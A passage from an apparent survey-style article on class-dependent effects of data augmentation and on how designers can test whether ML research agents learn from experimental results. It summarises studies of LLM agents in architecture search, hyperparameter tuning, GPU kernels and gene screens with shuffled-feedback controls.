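A network that gets 80% of every class right would also average 80%, so an agent that sees only the average might train longer or use a larger network. Per-class accuracy would be near 100% for six classes and near 50% for the other four. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other class, would show that the network labels about half the left shoes as right shoes and almost none as gloves. Errors that occur only within two pairs of classes, and equally often in both directions, suggest that some step in training erases the difference between the classes in each pair.

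An agent can also discover that flips do harm by comparing the averages of two runs, one with flips and one without. This comparison is enough to justify dropping flips, but it does not explain why they do harm or show that the six other classes may still benefit from them.

With more classes, the average can point the wrong way. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes and only one mirror pair. Without flips, accuracy is 70% in every class. Flips raise it to 73% in the 98 ordinary classes. In the mirror pair, the network recognizes the kind of object 73% of the time but has to guess the side, so accuracy falls to 36.5%. The average rises from 70% to 72.3%. In general, if a is the accuracy without flips, d the gain from them and c the share of classes in mirror pairs, flips raise the average when

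c < 2d / (a + d)

Here the limit is about 8% of classes, or four mirror pairs in 100 classes. If the instructions ask only for the highest average, an agent in such a task does better to keep flips than to drop them altogether. A designer who wants flips to count as a failure has to include enough mirror classes or score the worst class.

Published experiments show the same pattern with random cropping, which trains the network on randomly chosen parts of each image. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, always with flips, and reduced the smallest permitted crop from the whole image to 8% of it. Averaged over 20 runs at each setting, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. They also found that some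 classes can be identified from 8% of the image, while others start to become unidentifiable when about half of it is gone. An earlier study, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), compared pairs of runs with and without random crops and found that 12.3% of classes did worse with them.

Some of this harm comes from the labels in the test set. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored the models with labels that allow more than one correct answer per image. For the 50 classes that had lost most, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, so the effect is real, though smaller than Balestriero and colleagues reported.

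The two papers also disagree about the remedy. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images in the classes that suffered, but accuracy on those classes fell anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that cropping makes classes overlap. A crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars, and the solution is to crop cars less. They reduced cropping for the 50 classes that the network had increasingly predicted for images of other classes. This raised accuracy on the damaged classes from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered the overall average by about 0.1 points.

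The same applies to shoes. If an agent stops flipping left shoes but keeps flipping right shoes, a third of the training pictures that look like left shoes have the wrong label, while those that look like right shoes are all labeled correctly.

Later work finds that augmentation also affects classes unevenly in other settings. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, combined flips with increasingly severe crops on smaller datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10% of the image, while accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when they removed 36%. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the claim to methods that combine several training images into one. An agent that uses augmentation has good reason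 to check accuracy on each class.

### What automatic searches chose for digits

If the right augmentation depends on the data, a program can search for it by trial and error. Cubuk and colleagues' AutoAugment chose combinations of 16 image operations and trained a small network with each one. It used the network's accuracy on held-out images to guide the next choice, and tried about 15,000 combinations per dataset.

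On CIFAR-10, the program mostly chose changes of colour and contrast. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it often chose to shear or rotate the image, or to invert the colours, which it almost never did on CIFAR-10. These choices make sense because house numbers often appear at a slant and are equally readable as light on dark or dark on light. The program had no description of the data, so the difference came entirely from its results. Later searches with other methods gave similar results. *Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks* (2019) also arrived at inversion, shearing and rotation for SVHN, and *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) seemed to choose more geometric changes there than the original search chose for CIFAR-10.

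AutoAugment's 16 operations did not include flips, so these searches are not evidence that a program can learn to reject them. The researchers had already included flips in the standard preparation for CIFAR-10 and left them out for SVHN. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes the convention that flips are safe for ordinary classification but can be unsafe for digits and text. A designer should avoid digits in the variant because this exception is too well known.

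### Habit, mechanism and results

An agent could behave in three ways in the shoe task. It could add flips out of habit, because most image-training code includes them, and submit the result. It could read the class names, reason that a mirrored left shoe is a right shoe, and leave flips out before training anything. Or it could add flips, see accuracy near 50% on four classes, run the comparison and drop them.

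As with batch normalization, an agent that uses flips out of habit counts as persisting only if it keeps them after a comparison of runs, or the per-class accuracy, has shown that they hurt performance.

Reasoning from the mechanism is arguably the best of the three. It saves a training run, and a test that penalized it would reward agents for making avoidable mistakes. Both the agent that reasons from the class names and the agent that learns from its results should receive full marks for the final classifier. But only the second has shown that it changes its mind in response to experiments. The first already expected flips to fail because of the class names, so its results never contradicted its prior. The designer should record its run as missing data on that question, not as a pass or a failure.

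The designer can get the missing data by hiding the fact that orientation matters. The classes become numbers from 0 to 9, and the description mentions only photographs of products in ten categories. The images and the effect of flips stay the same.

| Behaviour | Version with class names | Version with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Adds flips and submits them | Adds flips and submits them |
| Reasoning from the description | Leaves flips out before the first run | Probably adds flips, and must then use the data |
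| Learning from results | Adds flips, then drops them | Adds flips, then drops them |

An agent that succeeds when the augmentations are named and fails when they are numbered can apply what it knows about flips but does not learn from its results. In the numbered version, an agent that can view images may open a few, notice the shoes and reason from there instead of experimenting, so the designer needs the log to tell which it did. Hiding the domain, which is also possible in architecture search, withholds information that an engineer would normally have, so a low score is weak evidence of how the agent would do with a full description.

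A null variant can catch agents that drop horizontal flips just because the task mentions orientation. Suppose the four special classes are upright mugs, upside-down mugs, upright vases and upside-down vases. A horizontal flip leaves an upright mug upright, so flips should still help.

The scoring should also accept repairs that keep flips. In this variant, the correct rule is to swap the label along with the image, so that a mirrored left shoe becomes an example of a right shoe. This gives the network more correct data than dropping flips would. Researchers already use similar repairs:

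- *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) mirrors half of the frames from a car's centre camera and reverses the sign of the steering angle to match.
- *SIGMA* (2026) concerns locating the part of an image that a text instruction changed. Flipping half the images left about 2.9% of training samples with an instruction that named the wrong side, so the corrected procedure does not flip images whose instructions contain words such as "left".
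- *Counting Fish with Temporal Representations of Sonar Video* (2025) counts fish swimming upstream and downstream. An ordinary horizontal flip increased the error, and a version adapted to sonar images reduced it.

An agent might guess that flips are risky even when the classes are numbered. A result from Cubuk and colleagues suggests a variant in which general knowledge would mislead the agent. Cutout, a known technique, blanks out a square patch of each training image. On the full SVHN dataset, with about 600,000 training images, it reduced one network's error from 1.5% to 1.3%. On a random sample of 1,000 SVHN images, it raised the same network's error from 13.2% to 32.5%, and a second network's from 12.3% to 24.2%. Augmentation usually helps most when data are scarce, so a small training set should make an agent more inclined to use Cutout. On a reduced CIFAR-10 with 4,000 images, Cutout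 cut the first network's error from 18.8% to 16.5%, so that dataset could serve as the null variant. The small SVHN task takes little compute, and a rise of 19 points would be hard to mistake for noise.

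## Architecture search and tuning where the usual choice is not the best

The closest measured evidence from machine learning itself dates from 2026, when several groups had language models design networks, choose training settings or optimize GPU code, and compared them with search programs that have no knowledge of machine learning. The language models sometimes kept to the usual choice when a better one existed. No group altered a task to make the usual choice fail, so the experiments are better evidence of how strongly models prefer familiar options than of whether bad results would change that preference.

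### Datasets that look like familiar ones

Neural architecture search is the automated search for a network design that suits a task. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents AgentNAS, a system in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the first part of the search. At each step the model can analyse the dataset by writing and running code, or propose up to eight networks with their training settings. The system trains each network briefly and returns the scores, and the model summarizes what worked, then proposes more. After at most 160 networks, the model divides the best one into interchangeable parts, and an evolutionary algorithm tests up to 160 combinations of alternative parts.

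Seven of the 17 test tasks come from Unseen NAS, a collection that Rob Geada, David Towers and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Insights from the use of previously unseen neural architecture search datasets*. They ran it as a competition whose entrants could not see the evaluation data. They also gave the data the shapes and sizes of well-known benchmarks, so that nobody could guess the subject:

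- AddNIST puts one handwritten digit in each colour channel of an image, and the label depends on the sum of the three. MultNIST uses the last digit of their product.
- CIFARTile joins four CIFAR-10 photographs into one image. The task is to say how many different classes they show.
- Chesseract encodes chess endgames from grandmasters' games as a stack of 12 small grids. The task is to predict a win for White, a draw or a win for Black.
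- Language and Gutenberg encode words as black and white pixels. The task is to name the language in one and the author in the other.
- GeoClassing contains satellite images, and the label is the European country that each one shows.

Jeong and colleagues compared five entries, and ResNet-18 had the highest error on all seven datasets. On CIFARTile, it misclassified 52.9% of test images, compared with 8.5% for the full AgentNAS system.

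AgentNAS's first network also did badly on CIFARTile, with an error of 69.6%, close to the 75% expected from guessing among four equally common classes. AgentNAS's language model had wrongly treated the data as ordinary photographs in four classes. Tuning only that network's training settings reduced the error to 57.2% with 160 evaluations. Letting the model also change the network reduced the error to 11.2% with the same number of evaluations.

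The error may have fallen because the model learned from its early failures. But the system keeps the best of up to 160 networks, so the error would also have fallen if the model had ignored every score and made varied proposals. Rerunning the search with scrambled scores would separate these explanations, and the next section describes such experiments.

### Searching with and without a description

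On the Unseen NAS tasks, Jeong and colleagues normally withheld the task description from the model. They gave it the shapes of the input and output, the error measure and a placeholder name, TASK_X, and it could still examine the data. For four datasets they repeated the search with the true description included, keeping the data, labels and training procedure the same.

| Dataset | What the blind model took the data to be | Error, blind | Error, with description |
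|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | Coloured variant of MNIST | 2.42% | 0.88% |
| MultNIST | Coloured variant of MNIST | 3.53% | 1.03% |
| Gutenberg | Pose, sensor or game data | 44.17% | 43.93% |
| Chesseract | Chess results (correct) | 31.39% | 35.34% |

The description removed about two thirds of the errors on AddNIST and MultNIST. The blind model had recognized the digits but missed the arithmetic that connects them to the label. Once it had the rule, it could use what it recalled about network design to build a suitable network. On Gutenberg the description made almost no difference, presumably because knowing that the pixels encode an author's words doesn't suggest any particular network.

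On Chesseract, the description seemed to hurt, and Jeong and colleagues read the logs to find out why. The blind model had tried several types of predictor, including a random forest, a convolutional network and a Transformer, before it recommended a design. The model with the description skipped these comparisons and went straight to designs that it associated with chess. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar tendency to explore less on the datasets where the description helped.

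The logs are better evidence than the scores, because the table compares single runs. Over ten runs, the blind system's error on Chesseract averaged 34.59%, with a standard deviation of 2.82 points and a median of 35.10%. The 35.34% reached with the description is therefore an ordinary result for the blind system, and the 31.39% was a lucky one. The blind model had also identified the data as chess positions, because 12 grids correspond to six kinds of piece for each of two players, and its network had a separate branch for each kind. Both models therefore had this information, but the blind one had to get it from the data. Jeong and colleagues don't count how often the model skipped exploration, and they leave a closer study to later work.

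The descriptions were all true, and no version of the chess task made the standard designs for chess a poor choice. CIFARTile is closer to a counterfactual variant, because it consists of photographs that standard networks classify well individually. But nobody ran AgentNAS on the matching original task or recorded how long it kept a standard network after poor scores.

### Conventional settings for decision trees

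Architecture search gives a model so much freedom that it is hard to say what the usual choice is. Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, are easier to compare. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 tuned 12 settings of XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The experiment used about 48,800 census records in two income classes. Li measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other.

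The agents read detailed results from training runs, proposed a change and kept it if the score on held-back training data improved. Li ran five variants three times each. One variant used three agents in parallel, each told to explore a different region of the search space. Two others used suggestions from a second model, OpenAI's Codex. All five settled on similar, conventional settings, with trees five to seven levels deep (XGBoost's default is six).

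Li also ran CMA-ES, a classical optimizer that samples settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the samples that scored well. It found a combination that no agent reached, with trees eight levels deep, an L2 penalty of 0.0001 (the default is 1) and a threshold of 6.18 for adding a branch (the default is zero). These settings almost remove the L2 penalty, which shrinks each tree's predictions and helps prevent overfitting, and rely instead on refusing branches that reduce the error too little.

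But the agents lost almost nothing by missing it. CMA-ES scored 0.9317 on the test set, while the simplest agent, which accepted only improvements, averaged 0.9314 and reached 0.9317 in its best run. Li notes that with three runs per variant, differences below about 0.005 cannot be distinguished from chance. Even XGBoost's default settings scored 0.9292, so all the methods lie within that margin. The agents' preference for conventional settings shows in their choices but did not measurably hurt their scores. They also used about 13 evaluations, compared with 50 for CMA-ES, so keeping to convention looks reasonable here.

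Agreement between runs doesn't prove recall either. In another of Li's tasks, agents tuned LoRA, a method that adapts a language model by training small added matrices. All three runs arrived at a ratio of eight between two of LoRA's settings. So did TPE, a classical optimizer that models which settings tend to score well and has no knowledge of LoRA, so that ratio scored well regardless of what the agents remembered. Agreement between agents is a sign of a shared prior only when an optimizer without that prior finds something different and better. On the census data, the optimizer's different choice was hardly better.

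Li also has some evidence that the agents used their data. About three quarters of the census records belong to one class, and XGBoost has a setting that gives the rarer class more weight. A simplified proposer, which saw only its ten best past configurations and their scores, set this weight between 1.05 and 1.15 in all three runs, almost ignoring the imbalance. The full agent could inspect the results in more detail and set the weight between 3 and 4. However, raising the weight for imbalanced data is standard advice, so the agent may only have recalled another known technique after seeing the data. Li acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate reasoning about the task from memory of good configurations.

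Li varied the rule for accepting changes, the number of agents and the model, but not the dataset. There was no version in which trees of depth six did badly.

### A default configuration mistaken for knowledge

When a tuning agent based on a language model takes an early lead, the lead may come from its starting configuration rather than the model, because these agents usually start from a fixed default that someone has already chosen well. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using eight tabular datasets with five random seeds each. Their tuning advisor started from a random forest of 100 trees before asking a language model, Claude Haiku, for new configurations.

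The default reached 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores the rest. Random search averaged 83.7% on its first try. The advisor's large apparent head start came from the default, since the program had not yet called the language model. Over the rest of the 12-evaluation budget, the model's proposals added 0.40 percentage points, but they made no measurable difference on the test data (−0.01 points). When Rodrigues and colleagues started random search from the same default, it caught up within five evaluations and led by 0.37 points after 12.

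This weakens a common argument for the value of a model's prior. Li's agents also started from a prepared configuration, and Li reports no control in which the classical optimizers started from the same one. Some of the agents' apparent efficiency may therefore come from the starting point, but how much is unknown.

On vehicle, one of the eight datasets, the advisor's preference did hurt its accuracy. The advisor's test accuracy was 73.3%, about the same as the default's 73.5%. Random search reached 82.4%, and the three other classical methods reached between 79.3% and 81.4%. Giving the advisor 40 evaluations instead of 12 did not help; its cross-validation score stayed at 76.1%.

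Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82.0% on the vehicle dataset. The other five stayed between 73% and 75%, including GPT-5-chat, which is much larger than some of the other four. All seven models tied when vehicle was excluded. They therefore treat the difference as an observation about one dataset and don't claim that stronger models avoid such traps in general.

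On vehicle, Haiku kept proposing configurations close to the default, and none of them beat it, so Haiku had no results that counted against the default. This is not persistence in the sense used here, because Haiku went wrong earlier, by choosing experiments that could not reveal the better option. The failure resembles the Chesseract run in which the model skipped its comparisons.

The experiment also does not show whether Haiku favored configurations it remembered or the one it was given. The researchers chose a sensible default, so the two were practically the same. Starting from a deliberately poor default would be a simple way to tell.

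### A language model tuning a language model

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) started every method from the same configuration. Their task comes from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent edits the training script of a small language model. Each trial trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes. Every method had 24 hours of training time, and the researchers ran each one three times.

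The metric was bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991. Most methods could change only 14 settings, but one agent could rewrite the whole script.

| Method | Best score (mean of three runs) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
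| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent editing the script, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent editing the script, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |

The agent limited to 14 settings hardly improved on the starting configuration. Random search did better even though more than half of its trials crashed. Ferreira and colleagues scaled each setting to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between consecutive successful trials. The agent moved by 0.057 on average, CMA-ES by 0.580 and random search by 1.382. The agent had about 289 trials and saw the results of earlier ones, so a lack of trials or feedback cannot explain why it stayed near the starting configuration.

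That is strong evidence of a narrow search, but it comes from a fairly small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Ferreira and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6 in this restricted role. When Opus could edit the script, it came within 0.0002 of TPE, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

The model's prior knowledge also helped when it was used on only some trials. Ferreira and colleagues built Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES runs the search but, on 30% of trials, shows its internal state to a language model and lets the model replace its proposal. With Opus 4.6, this produced the best score of all, 0.9739. In one trial with another model, CMA-ES proposed that every layer attend to a long stretch of text. The language model instead chose short stretches, which need less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, and the trial set a new best score for the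 run.

Increasing the model's share of the trials eventually reversed the gain. With Qwen3.5-27B, Centaur scored 0.9746 when the model controlled half the trials and 0.9902, close to the starting configuration's score, when it controlled 80%. Each score comes from two runs. The results suggest that the same knowledge can help or hurt, depending on whether something else moves the search away from familiar settings.

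Ferreira and colleagues varied the optimizer, the language model and the language model's share of the trials on one training task. They started from a mediocre configuration, not a well-known technique that they had made perform badly.

### Does feedback help only where the model has a strong prior?

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, argue that these weaknesses have a common cause. A classical optimizer has parameters θ that it updates after every trial. If x is a candidate and y its result, it follows

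x_{k+1} = q(θ_k)

θ_{k+1} = U(θ_k, x_{k+1}, y_{k+1})

A language model's weights θ stay fixed, and the results only change its context c, the text that it reads before answering:

x_{k+1} = q(θ, c_k)

c_{k+1} = π(c_k, x_{k+1}, y_{k+1})

Here q chooses the next candidate, U is the optimizer's update rule, and π is the agent program that adds results to the context. Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback can change the model's context but not how the model interprets it.

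This doesn't by itself show that a model cannot learn from results. The update rule of CMA-ES is fixed too, and a fixed function of the whole history of results can in principle implement any updating procedure, including the log-odds calculation for a known technique. Whether a particular model weighs its results properly has to be tested.

Their first experiments gave three language models as little knowledge of the problem as possible. The models had 50 trials to minimize an unknown function and were given only the allowed range and the history of results. On average, the models beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 randomly composed formulas, which had many low points. They lost to it on 60 of 100 problems based on physical systems, where the best point was isolated, and on 35 of 48 standard test functions with five variables.

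In a smaller experiment that may explain this, Redko and colleagues gave the models ten randomly chosen points and asked for five more. The models consistently proposed points close to the best one so far, even when the prompt told them to imitate Bayesian optimization, which deliberately samples uncertain regions. A model can therefore favor searching near its best result even when it has no prior knowledge of the answer. An agent with this habit would tend to adjust a failing technique's settings before trying a different technique.

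The main experiments were on GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices. Redko and colleagues compared CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming language, with TVM IR, a compiler's internal language that is much rarer in public code. To check how familiar two models were with each language, they measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible next tokens. By this measure, the models were 1.6 to 1.7 times as uncertain when writing TVM IR.

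In each round, one agent wrote a kernel. If it was correct, a second agent suggested ways to make it faster, and if it wasn't, another diagnosed the fault. The table gives the share of correct kernels in the first and fifth rounds, for the harder kernels with unusually small inputs.

| Model | CUDA, round 1 | CUDA, round 5 | TVM IR, round 1 | TVM IR, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33% | 44% | 65% | 35% |
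| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 17% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35% | 56% | 77% | 49% |

Correctness generally rose in CUDA and fell in TVM IR. Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when the model has seen many examples of a language and can destabilize its work when it has seen few.

The different starting points may also explain the result. The models received a working but unoptimized program in TVM IR, whereas in CUDA they had to translate one from Python. A loop that begins with most kernels correct spends its time altering working code, so it can break more kernels than a loop that begins with most of them broken. Starting points cannot fully explain the result, because with the usual input sizes gpt-oss-120b started lower in TVM IR than in CUDA on the harder kernels (34% against 44%) and still fell to 25%, while in CUDA it rose to 60%. But the two languages differ in the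 task as well as in familiarity, and Redko and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the effect to familiarity alone.

For the harder kernels with small inputs, between 23% and 40% of the TVM IR versions were both correct and faster than PyTorch's own compiler after five rounds, compared with at most 2% of the CUDA versions. Feedback made the models' work in TVM IR, the unfamiliar language, less reliable, but by this measure it was still much better than their work in CUDA.

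Changing the input sizes gives a cleaner comparison because the language stays the same. Redko and colleagues shrank one matrix multiplication from dimensions of 2048, 8192 and 4096 to 128, 512 and 256, and reduced other operations similarly. At the usual sizes, the agent writing TVM IR performed roughly as well as MetaSchedule, a classical tuning program for the same compiler. At the small sizes, MetaSchedule beat the agent on 65% to 71% of kernels, depending on the model. They explain that the models are biased toward settings suited to common sizes, while MetaSchedule is not.

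A separate experiment tested this directly by having two models write CUDA kernels for three operations, each at ten input sizes stated in the prompt. For one operation, matrix multiplication, three values of the performance settings accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, whatever the size. Also telling the models to pay attention to the sizes made no measurable difference. The best settings depended on size, however, and the models' fixed choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they could have been.

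Of all these experiments, this one is closest to a counterfactual variant. The task looks the same, but a familiar choice becomes a poor one as the input changes, and Redko and colleagues measured how much worse it performed. However, the models wrote each kernel once and received no speed measurements, so they had no results to disregard. When Redko and colleagues let models tune the settings of fixed kernels, the models tried a narrower range of values than TPE and ended with slower code. Neither experiment began with a version in which the usual settings were best and then gave the same agent evidence that they had stopped working.

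## Experiment planning when the reported results are scrambled

To test whether a search agent such as AgentNAS uses its results, researchers can run it once with the true results and once with the results shuffled among its experiments. In the shuffled run, a network that reached 60% accuracy may be given the score of one that reached 85%. The scores keep the same average and spread, but they no longer show which choices worked. The researchers judge both runs by the true results. If the agent does equally well in both, the reported results were not helping it choose.

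Jeong and colleagues did not run this control. The experiments that started the debate about it come from biology.

### Gene screens with shuffled results

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested an agent that chooses which genes to switch off in human cells. *BioDiscoveryAgent*, the paper that introduced the agent, had described it as designing experiments and reasoning about their outcomes without a separately trained model. Each of the five tasks replays a laboratory screen of more than 18,000 genes. Between 654 and 943 of these are hits, meaning that switching them off strongly changes some property of the cell. The agent picks 128 genes in each of five rounds, and after each round the program looks up the measurements and adds them to the prompt.

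For the control, Gupta and colleagues shuffled both the measurements and the labels that mark each gene as a hit or a miss. The table gives the number of hits after five rounds, averaged over five runs. The last row shows Linear UCB, a classical method that fits a linear model to the results so far and favours genes with a high or uncertain prediction. It uses a numerical description of each gene taken from separate cell experiments.

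| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.8 | 26 | 35 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true results | 39.4 | 44 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | 37 | 51 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45 |
| Qwen-2-7B, true results | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26 |
| Qwen-2-7B, shuffled | 29 | 32.4 | 29 | 24.2 | 35.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
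| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42 | 33.8 | 57.6 |
| Linear UCB | 110 | 98 | 51 | 75 | 87 |

The agents did better with shuffled results in nine of the 15 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models choose genes from prior knowledge and do not adapt to what they observe.

The two small models are weak evidence for this. With true results, Qwen found 139 hits over the five screens, fewer than the 152 from random choice, and shuffling can hardly harm an agent that is already at chance level. Claude's results are stronger evidence because it found 265 hits with true results and 270 with shuffled ones, so shuffling did not reduce its advantage over random choice.

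An agent might also ignore results because they contain nothing useful. Linear UCB's scores suggest that these results were useful, although the method also had knowledge from its description of the genes. In a stricter comparison, Gupta and colleagues described the genes to the classical methods using only the small language models' own internal representations. Linear UCB then beat the Qwen agent on all five screens but the Llama agent on only three. A second classical method, a Gaussian process, found 147.8 hits on IL2 and did worse than random choice on the other four screens. The paper's claim that classical methods consistently outperform the agents is therefore too strong, but the results evidently contained information that the agents missed.

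The abstract also mentions molecules, but Gupta and colleagues ran the shuffling control only on genes. The molecular tasks ask for the top tenth of a library by solubility, hydration energy or ionization energy. BioDiscoveryAgent tends to propose molecules that the library doesn't contain, so they instead tested a hybrid in which the language model names a few promising candidates and a program fills the batch with similar ones. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the better version of the hybrid found 43.6 hits on the hydration task, compared with 39 for Linear UCB, but Linear UCB did best on the other two. On the IL2 gene screen, replacing the model's candidates with random ones cut the hybrid's hits from 179.4 to 76, so much of the hybrid's performance there came from the model's prior.

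### Evidence that later models use the results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached a different conclusion after 800 independently replicated experiments. They used Cell Painting, which stains cells and measures changes in their appearance under a microscope. They compared an agent that revised its hypotheses after each round with a baseline that relied only on pretraining knowledge. The agent found more hits, but its gain disappeared when they shuffled the hit and miss labels. They put the effect at 13.0 hits (p = 0.003).

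The best strategy for using feedback gained 0.8 hits with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.32) and 11.0 with Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.003). Wainrib and colleagues infer that models learn from experimental feedback only above some threshold of capability. But the upgrade also cut the share of invented gene names from 33–45% to 3–9%. The older model may have learned from its results but then filled much of the next round with genes that do not exist. Two versions of one model are also too few to locate a threshold.

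*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 20 screens that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Each model chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, with a penalty for invented genes and unfilled places. The researchers left out the labels rather than shuffling them. GLM-5.1 scored 4.00 with labels and 3.65 without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 and 4.38. They report that removing the labels lowered performance consistently but only modestly across the models they tested. Since random choice scores about 1, both models kept roughly nine tenths of their advantage over it without seeing any results.

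This may be compatible with Gupta and colleagues' findings. Removing the labels lowered the two models' scores by 7% to 9%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that would be about four hits per screen, which is within the range of the differences in the table above. Gupta and colleagues averaged five runs and gave no standard errors, so they could easily have missed a loss of that size. Their data are stronger evidence against heavy reliance on the results than against slight reliance.

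Edwards and colleagues also show that there was more to learn from the results. They trained a small model, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens to choose the next genes from the results so far. When Gemini chose the first three rounds and AssayFormer the other seven, the score rose to 5.67. Some of that gain may come from AssayFormer having learned which genes are often hits. But AssayFormer also started slowly and improved as results accumulated, while Gemini's progress flattened.

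*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) also found that feedback helped in hypothesis building. In its system, a language model proposes hypotheses and a numerical program fits and compares them. The researchers hid the program's current beliefs, its report on where the predictions went wrong, or both. On both benchmarks, the final error was highest when the language model received neither and lowest when it received both. The program still chose experiments and weighed hypotheses in every version, so the difference comes from how the language model used the feedback.

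### Repeated feedback with no detectable gain

An agent can use its first results but gain nothing from later ones. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, examined this with a task closer to machine learning. Claude Opus 5 adjusted a small model that predicts how mutations affect a protein. Claude could change the data processing, the features, the training settings and the rule for choosing which mutations to measure next. The researchers replayed 36 existing datasets, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 in each of six rounds.

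One version of the agent received a diagnostic report every round and kept revising. Another made a single recommendation in the first round, and the program retrained the model with those settings in every later round. Zeng and Luo compared how well the resulting models ranked unseen mutations, using Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation. Repeated feedback changed Fisher's z by −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.028 to +0.007). It changed the share of the best mutations that the model found by +0.0005 (−0.012 to +0.013).

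These intervals exclude a large benefit, but Zeng and Luo do not claim that the two versions are equivalent. Despite the lack of a gain, the starting settings were not the best available, since a later check found settings that improved z by 0.072. The language model's edits also helped when a fixed rule chose the measurements. With random measurements, they raised z by 0.043 over no edits. Zeng and Luo did not run a single-recommendation version of that arrangement, so they don't know whether feedback contributed to the gain.

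*FGSS-BO* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) included a control in which only the agent's list of explicit hypotheses received shuffled results. The part that predicts each candidate's outcome kept the true ones. The list is added to an existing optimizer, and a language model revises it as results arrive. One task was to improve a protocol for turning stem cells into retinal cells, with ten initial results and 20 further trials.

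With true results, the difference in the best outcome was +0.0275 (95% interval −0.0232 to 0.0850), and the difference in average progress during the search was −0.0349 (−0.1236 to 0.0631). Both intervals include zero, and they come from six pairs of runs with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The best outcome had risen from 0.691 with the original optimizer to 0.813 with the version that added the hypothesis list, and about three quarters of that gain remained when the list was built on shuffled results. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the other changes to the search, such as the rules that keep the candidates varied. The control cannot show whether the whole agent used its results, because much of the agent still had the true ones.

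### Auditing a research agent's discovery

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* brings this kind of control to AI research agents. In it, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests whether an agent needed its experiments to reach a result. It has three stages, which they call gates:

1. A hidden test confirms that the result is a real improvement on a baseline.
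2. Fresh agents with the same model, budget, starting information and web pages try to match the result, but receive no history from the original run and no new measurements. Any method counts. If one of them succeeds, the claim fails.
3. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point. One receives true feedback and the other a neutral reply without useful measurements.

If none of n agents succeeds at the second gate, the upper confidence limit on the chance that another one would is

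p = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the permitted error rate. With α = 0.01 and 96 agents, the limit is 4.7%. This leaves room for rare successes. If the true chance were 1%, 96 attempts would find at least one success only 62% of the time.

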